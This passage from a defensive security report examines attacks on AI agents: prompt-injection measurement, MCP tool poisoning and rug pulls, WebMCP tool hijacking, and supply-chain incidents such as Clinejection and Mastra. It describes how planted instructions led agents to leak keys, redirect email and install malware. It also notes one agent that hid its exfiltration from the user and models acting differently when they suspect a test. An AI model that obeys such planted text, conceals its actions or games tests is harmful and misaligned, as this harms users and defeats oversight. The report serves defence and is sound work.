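Errors can just as easily make an agent look too safe. An attack can't succeed if the planted instruction never reaches the agent or if the model can't use its tools. For example, qwen2.5-coder:7b failed all ten of Shaw's trivial tool tasks, so Shaw treats its security as unmeasurable rather than good. INFUSE's spending cap had the same effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

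The purchasing firm should ask the same questions about its own audit. Its agent made no wrong payments on 60 doctored invoices, but if the invoice reader dropped the doctored lines while extracting the text, the planted instructions never reached the agent. Saved copies of the agent's context would show whether they did. The firm could also give the same invoices to a weak model that is known to obey planted instructions. If that model makes no wrong payments either, the test is probably faulty.

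Shaw also tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, with the corrected harness. One of the 43 attacks succeeded (2.3%). With so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 12.1%, which is too wide to show whether one defence works better than another. In the successful attack, the agent sent the data out and told the user only that it had done the requested task.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

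All the rates so far come from attacks written in advance. A fixed test like this is easy to repeat and gives every model the same attacks. Real attackers can be adaptive, meaning they can study the defence, watch how the agent responds and revise the attack.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of a defence, can overturn a good result against fixed attacks. According to Shaw, Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against indirect injection in 2025 and broke all of them with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than half the time. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, found that defences against both jailbreaks and injections routinely fail against adaptive attacks even when they look strong against fixed ones.

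Later work supports this. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition, reported in March 2026, in which entrants hijacked all 13 models, with more than 8,000 successful attacks across 41 scenarios. For more recent models, the evidence comparing fixed and adaptive attacks comes from jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, usually within one or two revisions. Jailbreak rates can't be used to estimate injection rates, but the study shows that a model can resist nearly every fixed attack and still fail against an adaptive one.

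Developers now build adaptive attackers. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to pursue a goal by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again, using about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. The company also used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol. A low failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red would therefore partly reflect that training, and another attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never tested.

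The fraudster with the toner page can adapt the attack without feedback from the purchasing firm, because anyone can buy access to a popular model, test attacks in private and publish only what worked. The firm's agent would encounter the text once, after many attempts elsewhere. However, the fraudster would have to guess the firm's harness and instructions, and INFUSE's replays suggest that many attacks fail when the harness changes.

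### What the developers report

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The injection results in these cards are hard to compare because the test conditions differ so much, sometimes within a single card.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a single attack success rate could mislead a buyer about the model's vulnerability. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed, even without added safeguards. In a system that operated a graphical interface, with the model's extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

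Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario. These figures would show much stronger resistance if they are the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, rather than the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Anthropic stated that Mythos 5, the version of the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result up to then on an injection benchmark by the company Gray Swan.

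OpenAI's figures separate direct from indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, and more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. GPT-6 Sol showed the same pattern in October. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives its robustness as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which is a 2.87% failure rate. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads invoices and web pages, and quoting only the 99.99% would mislead the agent's owner. Neither figure can be compared with Anthropic's 0.41%, which comes from different attacks and tasks.

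OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its larger model, as significantly more robust to injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer can't work out from that comparison how often Astra obeys injected instructions.

All of these figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and a new model needs its own test. The card for Fable 5.2 has a section on injection in agents, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A firm choosing that model should start with that section rather than with Fable 5's result.

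### From a test rate to an agent at work

A low rate is evidence that an agent can resist planted instructions. If it withstands a broad set of fixed attacks that were shown to have reached it, it will probably withstand most of what is on the open web now, where nearly all the planted instructions found by scans come from a few dozen crude templates. If it also withstands hundreds of attempts by an adaptive attacker, a fraudster will need more effort or luck to succeed.

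The rate measures how often an attack succeeds once the agent encounters it. The chance that the agent will be hijacked next month also depends on how often it encounters attacks, which depends on what it reads and who wants to steal from its owner. An agent with a 3% rate that reads only internal files may be safer than one with a 0.3% rate that opens hundreds of strangers' emails a day.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more wary of planted text in an obvious test than in an ordinary invoice, the measured rate of obeying planted instructions will be too low. OpenAI's finding concerns tests in general, so how much this awareness affects injection results is unknown.

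A rate also covers only the routes that the testers used. The firm's test with 60 invoices doesn't measure how often the agent obeys instructions planted in toner pages. Even good scores on both would leave out the supplier lookup tool's description, which the harness puts into the context before the agent reads any invoices. Shaw's tests exclude attacks through tool descriptions.

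## Poisoned tools and tools that change after approval

The company that runs the supplier lookup writes the tool's description, decides what the tool returns, and can change both after the firm has approved the tool. Someone who controls a tool can therefore influence an agent in more ways than someone who controls a web page, sometimes even if the agent never uses the tool.

### An MCP connection, step by step

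MCP documents call the program that connects to a server the client. In the purchasing agent, the client is part of the harness. An attacker can act at every step of the connection:

1. The firm adds the lookup to a configuration file, which holds either the address of a remote server or a command that starts a server on the firm's own computer. Anyone who can edit the file can substitute another server or command.
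2. The harness requests the list of tools. For each one, the server sends a name, a description, a specification of the inputs, and sometimes hints about its behaviour, such as that it only reads data. The server's operator can write anything in these fields. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, point out that the protocol doesn't check the description, and that the input specification contains further free text that the model also reads.
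3. The harness adds all of this to the context, next to the descriptions from every other connected server. Instructions in one description can now affect anything the agent does.
4. The user approves the tool, or a single call to it. If the dialog leaves out part of the description or the inputs, an attacker can hide things there.
5. The model requests a call and the harness sends the inputs to the server. The server's operator receives everything in them, including any private data that a planted instruction made the model add.
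6. The server runs its code and returns a response, which the harness adds to the context. The response can contain false data or new instructions.

The harness can repeat step 2 at any time, and the server may then send a different list.

Someone other than the tool's operator can poison it. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live MCP servers in July and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and a flaw that let outsiders override a model's instructions. An intruder could use such a flaw to poison an honest company's tool. An attacker can sometimes poison just the responses by writing something the tool will later return, such as a supplier's profile in the lookup tool's database.

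### Poisoned descriptions, poisoned responses, interference and rug pulls

| Term | What it means | In the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description (tool poisoning) | Instructions for the model in a tool's description or other metadata | The lookup's description directs the agent to attach recent invoices to every query |
| Poisoned tool response | Output that carries planted instructions or false data | The lookup returns a fraudster's account number |
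| Interference between tools (shadowing) | Text from one tool changes how the agent uses another | A currency converter's description directs the agent to add a fee whenever it uses the payment tool |
| Rug pull | A change that makes a tool harmful after approval | The lookup works properly for a month, then starts doing any of these things |

A rug pull is an attack introduced after a tool has been approved. The attack can be a poisoned description, a poisoned response or interference with another tool, and any of these can also be present from the start.

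An auditor who reads the full tool list will see a poisoned description before the agent calls any tool. A poisoned response appears only after a tool is called, and the server can return clean responses to a tester. Interference is hard to reconstruct afterwards because the log may show calls only to the trusted tool.

A server that works correctly can still return a poisoned response. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog describes a demonstration in which researchers put malicious text in a Google Calendar event. An MCP calendar server returned the event as it should, but the agent also had a tool for running code on the user's computer, so the text could lead to damage. According to the blog, risk depends on the whole session rather than on any one server, since users routinely combine tools from several. An auditor who approves the calendar tool and the code tool separately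 has not checked whether they are safe together.

False data in a tool's response is harder to defend against than a planted instruction. The employee told the purchasing agent to take bank details from the lookup, so the agent is meant to rely on the details it returns. An agent that ignored every planted instruction would still pay the fraudster if the lookup returned the fraudster's account number. To catch this, the firm would need evidence from another source, such as a record of the account it paid last time.

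### The Invariant Labs demonstrations

The security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning". Its *MCP Security Notification*, published on April 1, 2025, described two attacks on Cursor, a popular coding agent.

In one experiment, researchers gave Cursor a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private login key and a file of credentials for other MCP servers, send both in an extra input, and hide this from the user. Cursor followed the instructions. It showed a confirmation dialog before the call, but even the expanded view didn't show the whole input, so a careful user would have approved the call without seeing that it contained the key.

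The other attack used a trusted email tool and a malicious server that again offered only an addition tool. In the addition tool's description, the attacker claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The changed address appeared only in the inputs of the email call. The attack worked without Cursor calling the addition tool, so removing a tool that an agent never uses can make the agent safer.

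Invariant also warned that a server could change a tool's description after approval, and demonstrated this the same month with a tool that offered a random fact of the day. ClawSafety (2026) reports that the description was harmless when the harness first loaded it, but on the second load it contained an instruction to forward the user's WhatsApp messages to another number. This rug pull delivered a poisoned description, which interfered with the trusted WhatsApp tool. A scan at installation would have found nothing wrong because the description was still harmless.

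A later demonstration by Microsoft resembles the purchasing agent example more closely. According to Rankiteo's *Microsoft Warns Poisoned MCP Tool Descriptions Can Make AI Agents Leak Data*, an attacker changed the description of an approved tool that adds details to invoices. The agent then collected unpaid invoices and sent them to an outside server as part of a routine task.

### What changed, and whether the harness could notice

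The researchers ran these demonstrations on systems they had set up. Two cases from the summer and autumn of 2025 involved widely used products, and only one of the cases is known to have harmed anyone.

The case without known victims is CVE-2025-54136, a flaw in Cursor that Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of Check Point disclosed in August. Programmers on the same project often share its configuration file. One of them could add a harmless MCP entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its command with a malicious one. According to Check Point's summary, *CVE-2025-54136*, Cursor ran the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again. The attack didn't have to deceive the model, because the harness itself ran the command.

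According to Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker needed write access to the shared project or to the victim's computer. Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, and Cursor fixed it on July 29. Cyber Security News reports that since the fix, any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggers a new approval request. Tenable states that nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

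The fix covers the configuration file, which only specifies where to find a server or how to start it. The random-fact tool's description could change while its entry in that file stayed the same. A harness receives the new description, so it can still detect the change if it has kept the approved text, or a hash of it, for comparison.

A server's code can change while the configuration and the description stay the same. This happened with postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that the package's author, who had no connection with Postmark, had added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked as advertised. The altered version still sent email as described, so comparing descriptions would not have detected the change.

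Real users had installed postmark-mcp, and the altered version sent a stranger a copy of any email sent through it. It is unclear how many people used that version to send email. By April 2026, the security vendor PolicyLayer (2026) had found no confirmed rug pull with named victims.

Users of postmark-mcp ran its code on their own computers, so they could have compared the new version with the old. The supplier lookup runs on its owner's computers, so the purchasing firm has no code to compare. The firm sees only the answers, which are supposed to vary. Even the lookup's owner might not notice if an intruder changed one account number in the database and left the code alone.

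### What the MCP specification requires

Under the July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server's tool list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request, though it may depend on the caller's login. A compliant server therefore gives a scanner and a customer with the same access the same list. A malicious server can break this rule, and Shen and colleagues note that MCP does not require a cryptographic check of a server's identity or content.

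The server also has to state how long a harness may treat a stored copy of the list as fresh, for example five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this figure a hint and allows the server to change the list sooner. A harness can therefore hold an outdated description for a few minutes after the code behind the tool has changed. Change notices don't solve this problem, since a malicious server has no reason to send one.

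The specification requires a harness to treat a server's hints about its tools as untrusted unless the server is trusted. According to a March 2026 post on the project's blog, this is because a server can label a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. Under the protocol, each harness determines which servers to trust, and most trust every server that has been installed, according to the same post. In those harnesses, installing a server is enough to exempt its hints from the requirement.

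The rules on consent mostly apply when a user first sets up a server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a harness that offers one-click setup of local servers must show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. The specification's page on tools does not require the harness to ask again when a tool's description changes, and PolicyLayer criticised the version in force in April for the same omission.

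Harness makers can go further than the specification, as Cursor did for configuration changes, but many did not at first. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients did not request approval again after a tool's description changed. According to the March blog post, no MCP client showed the servers' hints in its approval prompts. A firm can check its own harness by connecting and approving a test server, changing a sentence in a tool's description and seeing whether a new prompt appears.

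Some approval prompts have also failed because the action ran before the check. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a flaw in older versions of Claude Code, since fixed, that let a project's code run before the user had accepted the prompt to trust the project. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers finds that researchers study MCP threats and time-of-check to time-of-use gaps separately, although in both cases a system acts on a state that it never validated or that changed after validation.

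Most servers had not adopted the July revision by late autumn. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, contacted 1,000 randomly chosen entries from the official MCP registry on November 24. Of the 549 whose protocol version they could determine, 72.9% answered only in the old protocol, down from 79.7% a month earlier. A harness that has to reach most servers still needs to support the older rules.

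### How common tool poisoning is, and how often it worked in early tests

MCPTox, a benchmark from August 2025, tested attacks that plant instructions in tool descriptions, using a setting built from 45 live servers and 353 of their tools. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model. All the models tested are now old, so the figure shows that the method could work well but doesn't show how well it works today.

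In June 2025, Hasan and colleagues reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of the open-source MCP servers they analysed. Their static analysis could find suspicious text in a server's files, but it couldn't show whether the author meant harm or whether any agent obeyed the text. It would also miss a server that turned malicious later. Padilla notes that a live server can differ substantially from its registry entry because of version differences, added software or the operator's settings. Shen and colleagues cite community reports of poisoned descriptions in two MCP directories, Smithery and Glama, but don't give a rate.

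The 5.5% is therefore a dated estimate of how much suspicious text was in public code. Multiplying it by 72.8% would not give an agent's risk, because firms don't choose their tools at random and the models have changed.

### WebMCP: tools that a website offers

WebMCP lets a website offer tools to a visiting agent. A toner shop could provide one tool for checking stock and another for placing an order, and the agent would call them instead of reading the page and clicking its buttons. The tools arrive with the page, so they are not on the list that the firm audited on day 0, and whoever runs the site can change them between visits.

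Di Maio noted at the time that the security and privacy section of the February 2026 draft contained only a placeholder linking to another document, and that Chrome was shipping an early preview that users had to switch on. In June, Chrome for Developers (2026) warned that a website can hide instructions in the names, inputs or descriptions of its tools, and that an honest site's tool can return instructions that someone else wrote, for example in a user comment. Such instructions can do more harm than those on a page read by a logged-out visitor, because an agent in the browser may be logged in to the user's accounts.

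A WebMCP tool can also extract information without containing any instruction. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides from November 2025, gives the example of a dress shop whose tool has an input for the buyer's size. An agent that knows the user's size may fill it in, even though the user never mentioned it. A site could learn a lot about its visitors by adding more inputs.

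In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on agents built with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They assumed the attacker controlled a script that an honest site loads from elsewhere, such as advertising code. The agents had four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, checking out of a shop and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool, which immediately sent the task's data to the attacker.

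| What the attacker's script does | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | User's task completed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a genuine tool with one of the same name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Registers the name before the genuine tool can | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Adds a tool whose description calls it a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Makes that claim inside a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |

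The near-perfect scores for replaced tools are weak evidence about the models, because an agent that sees only one checkout tool, with the right name, has no reason to avoid it. These attacks were also conspicuous, because the malicious tool usually stopped the task at the first step. An attacker might avoid this by returning a believable result, but Lee and colleagues did not test that.

Whether an agent called the tools presented as a required step depended on the model's judgement, and the three models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 never called the malicious tool with the very long description in 40 runs, which Lee and colleagues call systematic immunity. But the usual 95% interval for that result includes true rates of up to 8.8%, and the same model called the tool with the shorter description in 38% of runs. The agents also usually finished the user's task, as they did in INFUSE.

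Timing mattered too. In a separate test, replacing a tool worked every time if the script did it before the agent started, but never worked after the agent had fetched its list of tools. Adding tools presented as a required step had no such cut-off. This succeeded in 82% of runs when the script added them before any sensitive data had entered the context, and in 28% when it added them just before the agent's final action.

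Lee and colleagues also varied the tool's fields one at a time. When the malicious tool had a neutral description, no agent called it. When the only change was a false hint that the tool was read-only, agents called it in 87% of runs on average. Because an attacker can falsely label a tool read-only, this result exposes a weakness in Chrome's advice to assume that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly state otherwise. The MCP project's blog takes the safer position that a read-only hint from an untrusted server does not justify skipping a confirmation.

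An attacker who can run a script on a shop's page can already alter the page or copy what the customer types into it. The malicious tool also gives the attacker access to information the agent brings from elsewhere, such as the purchasing agent's notes on other suppliers. Chrome recommends limiting which sites an agent can contact during a task. This would make it harder to send that information to an unrelated site, but it would not help if the toner shop itself were collecting the notes.

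## Poisoned software packages and updates

An agent also runs software packages on its owner's computers, and these can usually access the same files and passwords as the program that loads them. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches the victim through a component, such as a package, that the victim gets from someone else and trusts. One example was the postmark-mcp package, which copied users' emails to a stranger. The computer runs the package's code whether or not that code is in the model's input, so the attacker doesn't have to manipulate the model.

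### How new code reaches an agent

The invoice reader is a direct dependency of the agent because the purchasing firm chose it. The packages installed with the reader are indirect dependencies, which nobody at the firm chose.

Each package has a manifest, a file that lists its dependencies and the versions it accepts. In npm's notation, a caret before 1.11.21 allows any later version below 2.0.0. The next install normally fetches the newest version allowed. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact versions from an earlier install, but only if the next install uses it.

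Many packages contain install scripts, which npm runs automatically during installation. Maintainers use them for jobs such as compiling a component, but an attacker can use them to run code on a computer even if no program there uses the package. Developers can switch these scripts off, but the rest of the package still runs when a program loads it. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a September case, involving a package with millions of downloads, in which the attackers avoided install scripts for this reason.

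Reading a project's public source code doesn't show that its package is safe either, because a registry distributes the file that a maintainer uploads, and that file can differ from the source.

### What a stolen publishing credential allows

Maintainers often publish with a token, a long string that lets a program upload new versions without a person logging in. The registry accepts the token from anyone, so a thief can use it to publish a malicious version under the package's usual name. Users whose specified version range includes the new version get it at their next install.

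Some malware spreads by stealing more of these credentials. In October 2026 attackers compromised the npm package tensorlake. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that the malware inside could steal credentials and republish compromised packages.

Trusted publishing reduces the danger by replacing long-lived tokens with short-lived credentials for one specified build process, but it can also fail. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in npm's implementation that exposed packages with a combined 10 million downloads.

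### Three effects on an agent

| Effect | In the purchasing agent's firm | Does the agent itself change? |
|---|---|---|
| The package changes the agent | A new version of the invoice reader swaps account numbers in the text it extracts | Yes, it now pays the wrong account |
| The package uses the agent's credentials | A new version copies the payment tool's key to a thief, who makes payments directly | No, it works as before |
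| An agent installs the package in someone else's software | The firm's coding agent adds a malicious package to a customer's web shop | No, but the web shop does |

Strictly speaking, a package alters an agent's capabilities or conduct only if it changes the agent, as postmark-mcp did. A package can also write itself into an agent's settings, so that the change remains after the package is removed.

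The distinction affects what a repeated audit could find. If the firm ran its 60 doctored invoices again, it would probably notice swapped account numbers. It would not notice a stolen key, because the agent would still pay every invoice correctly.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm. On February 17, 2026, someone published version 2.3.0 of the command-line program without authorisation, and it installed a different agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. The events that led to this release began two months earlier with a third agent.

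In December 2025 Cline's developers set up an agent running Claude to sort issues, which are users' public bug reports. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on the build machine. The agent's harness inserted the issue's title into the prompt, so a stranger could plant instructions there, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

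In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) explains how this could lead to a stolen publishing token. When Khan tested planted titles on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed them in every attempt and installed a package whose install script ran Khan's code. The model requested the installation, but npm ran the script before the model could inspect it.

The issue-sorting agent had no permission to publish, but its job shared a cache of reusable build files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who could run code in the agent's job could plant files in the cache, and the nightly job would later load them while it had access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish regular releases. Reviewing the agent's own permissions would not have exposed this route through the shared cache.

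Khan reported the problem privately on January 1, tried several more times to reach Cline, and published the findings on February 9. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. It then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

On February 10 an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token and that an audit of all releases since December 21 had found nothing unauthorised. The audit was right about past releases, but the exposed npm token still worked. Six days later, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0.

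The poisoned version of Cline added only an install script that fetched the latest version of OpenClaw. The main program was identical to the one in version 2.2.3, with matching hashes, so a user who compared only the main program would have found no change. Cline published a clean version after about eight hours.

Version 2.3.0 of Cline installed a second agent, OpenClaw. A firm that had audited only Cline would not have checked OpenClaw. The update didn't change the Cline agent or use its credentials, and it didn't need an agent to install it. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's security advisory, describes OpenClaw as unrelated and non-malicious. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who rated the overall impact as low, partly because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service.

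Prompt injection very likely played a part in the theft of the token. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes recovering a deleted issue from January 28 whose title closely followed Khan's tests. An account unrelated to Khan had posted it, and Khan's test copy had been public until shortly before the investigation. Khan also found signs of cache tampering in failed nightly releases between January 31 and February 3. But Bargury couldn't recover the code that the planted title led to, and Khan describes the issue-sorting agent only as the most obvious route.

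If the attacker did use that route, an issue title rather than a package changed the issue-sorting agent's behaviour. The agent then installed the attacker's package on Cline's build machine, which let the attacker reach software that other people used.

Bargury thinks the culprit was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, but objects to Cline's low severity rating. The damage was small because the person with the token chose to add something harmless. That person could instead have published malware to the same users or changed how the Cline agent behaved.

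### Mastra: a clean version first

In one evening in June 2026, attackers published poisoned versions of more than a hundred packages from Mastra, a framework for building agents. According to Mastra's incident report, as summarised in Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond* (2026), the attack began when a current employee received a message from a hijacked LinkedIn account and clicked a link during a call. Mastra required maintainers to complete a second login step, but its settings allowed anyone with a token to publish without it.

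The attackers exploited version ranges. According to Microsoft (2026), they first published easy-day-js, which imitated the popular date library dayjs and contained only legitimate code. About 18 hours later they released version 1.11.22 with a malicious install script, and 19 minutes after that they began publishing the poisoned Mastra packages. Each of these packages accepted version 1.11.21 of easy-day-js, the clean one, or any later version. A reviewer who looked up the version named in the manifest would have found harmless code, while npm installed the newer, malicious version. The change did not appear in Mastra's public source code.

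Counts of the poisoned packages differ, partly because the sources counted different things. Cybersecurity Help's *Over 140 Mastra npm packages compromised in supply chain attack* (2026) gives 144 malicious versions within 88 minutes, while Mastra attributes 116 packages in 25 minutes to the stolen token. The security company JFrog reached 144 by counting easy-day-js along with 143 Mastra packages. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the affected packages together had more than 1.1 million downloads a week, which shows how many installs were at risk but not how many victims there were.

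The install script downloaded a program that stayed on the computer after the package was removed, listed the user's cryptocurrency wallet extensions and waited for further commands. Mastra's own code was largely unchanged, and neither Microsoft nor Penligent describes an agent that behaved differently. The attackers gained the same access as the user who ran the install, including any credentials that an agent used from that account. They could have used that access to alter an agent later, but there is no evidence that they did.

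Microsoft attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group. Microsoft's researchers spotted the compromise because someone had uploaded the new version of the main package by hand, from an account with an anonymous email address, while Mastra's automated build had published all the earlier versions.

### PromptMink: packages written for agents to choose

In the campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink, the attackers had to get developers or their agents to choose an unfamiliar package, whereas developers in the Mastra attack installed a framework they already trusted. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes one success, on February 28, 2026, when a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) added a package to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous cryptocurrency trading agent. The commit listed Claude Opus as a co-author.

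The package, @solana-launchpad/sdk, was bait that offered working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malware itself. But along with many ordinary packages, it depended on @validate-sdk/v2, which was presented as a data validation tool and stole secrets. This setup let the attackers replace the malicious package while keeping the bait. When npm removed an earlier malicious package on October 7, 2025, they released @validate-sdk/v2 with identical code the same day, then made the bait depend on it.

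In this incident, the coding agent helped install a malicious package in someone else's software, but its own capabilities and conduct stayed the same. The trading agent then ran the malware, which could steal the credentials to its users' wallets. Pezo does not report that the trading agent made different trades, so the effect was theft of credentials rather than a change in conduct.

Pezo argues that the attackers were probably aiming at coding agents, because they published so many packages and used the documentation to promote how well each one worked. By April the campaign had produced more than 300 versions of 60 packages. Pezo attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

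There is some evidence that agents chose the bait packages themselves, but it is weak. A co-author line shows that Claude Opus helped make the commit, but the developer may have told it which package to use. A bot on Moltbook, a forum for agents, wrote in January that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed. Pezo also writes that these packages were better at fooling coding agents than people, but gives no rates for either.

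### A poisoned agent update in October 2026

On October 29, 2026, attackers placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace run by Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Cursor's *Security notice* puts the number of affected users at no more than 5,000. The copies were available for about 11 hours, according to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), and Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user changes the setting. Someone who had approved the genuine extension months earlier could therefore receive the malicious one without doing anything.

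The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that attackers inserted 66 lines ahead of the extension's real code. Those lines gave the attackers' login key access to the user's account, sent the attackers details of the machine and tried to open a connection for remote login. The remote login failed on most Windows and macOS machines because turning on the necessary service requires administrator rights. Updating to the clean version did not remove the attackers' key.

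In this case the attackers modified an agent's own software, but none of these accounts describes Claude Code handling requests differently. The added code targeted the user's account, which also gives access to the agent's files and credentials. A firm that reran its behavioural tests that afternoon could have seen perfect results even though the agent was running on a compromised machine.

Cursor later traced the breach to one of its suppliers. According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), attackers obtained an access key held by Fireworks AI, which Cursor used for training and running models. The key opened a store of records from past coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Some of these records still contained credentials, which the attackers used to enter more of Cursor's systems. Cursor said a credential stolen there let the attackers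 place the malicious copies in the marketplace's cache (Rojas, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, 2026). A customer auditing the Claude Code extension would have had no reason to look at Fireworks AI or a year-old session record.

### Ordinary software attacks, or something new

Attackers stole publishing tokens, imitated popular packages and abused install scripts long before anyone used coding agents. Sapphire Sleet compromised Axios, a general-purpose JavaScript library for web requests, two months before it compromised Mastra. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the Cline attack as a new combination of familiar techniques, and Cline agrees.

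Almost nothing about the Mastra attack was specific to agents. The same attack would have worked on any popular framework, and the same defences would have helped. The other incidents differ from ordinary attacks in up to three ways.

The malicious versions of Cline, Mastra's packages and the Claude Code extension were available for hours, so the damage depended on how many installs happened in that time. PromptMink lasted much longer, and its attackers were still releasing new versions of @validate-sdk/v2 in March 2026, more than five months after the first. A developer might look at an unfamiliar package before installing it, whereas an agent can install several during one task without anyone reading their names. Agents probably make the problem worse, but automated build servers were already installing packages unattended, and none of these incident reports compares agents' installs with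 people's, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Permissions make a clearer difference. Cline's agent could run commands in response to an issue's title, which a conventional program for sorting bug reports would have stored as text. Cline concludes that letting a model run commands while it processes untrusted input is equivalent to letting every GitHub user run them. Khan recommends conventional remedies, such as giving the agent fewer tools and keeping shared caches out of release jobs. Agents also leave credentials in new places, such as Cursor's session records. But developers' own accounts already hold many valuable credentials, and the Mastra attackers could reach those without an agent.

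The strongest argument that poisoned packages pose a new kind of threat is that agents choose packages. Criminals have always tried to trick developers into installing malware, but they couldn't test a lure beforehand on the developer they meant to fool. With a popular coding agent, they can keep rewriting a malicious package's documentation until the agent picks it. Pezo considers this advance testing the main difference from deceiving people. The same lure might then work on many developers who use that model. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports Amazon's assessment that attackers are beginning to probe AI-based code systems.

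The purchasing agent's exposure to these risks depends on its permissions. As audited, it cannot install anything, so it faces the same package risk as any other program that uses the invoice reader. If the firm later lets it install packages to handle unusual invoice formats, strangers who write package descriptions can influence which code it runs, and the day-0 list of its packages will soon be out of date.

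## Agent skills and instruction files as a route of attack

The purchasing agent had no skills on day 0. Suppose that on day 9 an employee installs a skill from a public marketplace so that the agent can reclaim the VAT on foreign orders. The model, tools and payment limit stay the same, but the agent now works from a stranger's instructions, and perhaps a stranger's code, on a job that involves invoices and money.

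### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill is a folder. Its main file, SKILL.md, has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts, a list of the packages they need, and reference documents. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, describe how a coding agent loads a skill in three steps:

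1. When a session starts, the agent reads the header.
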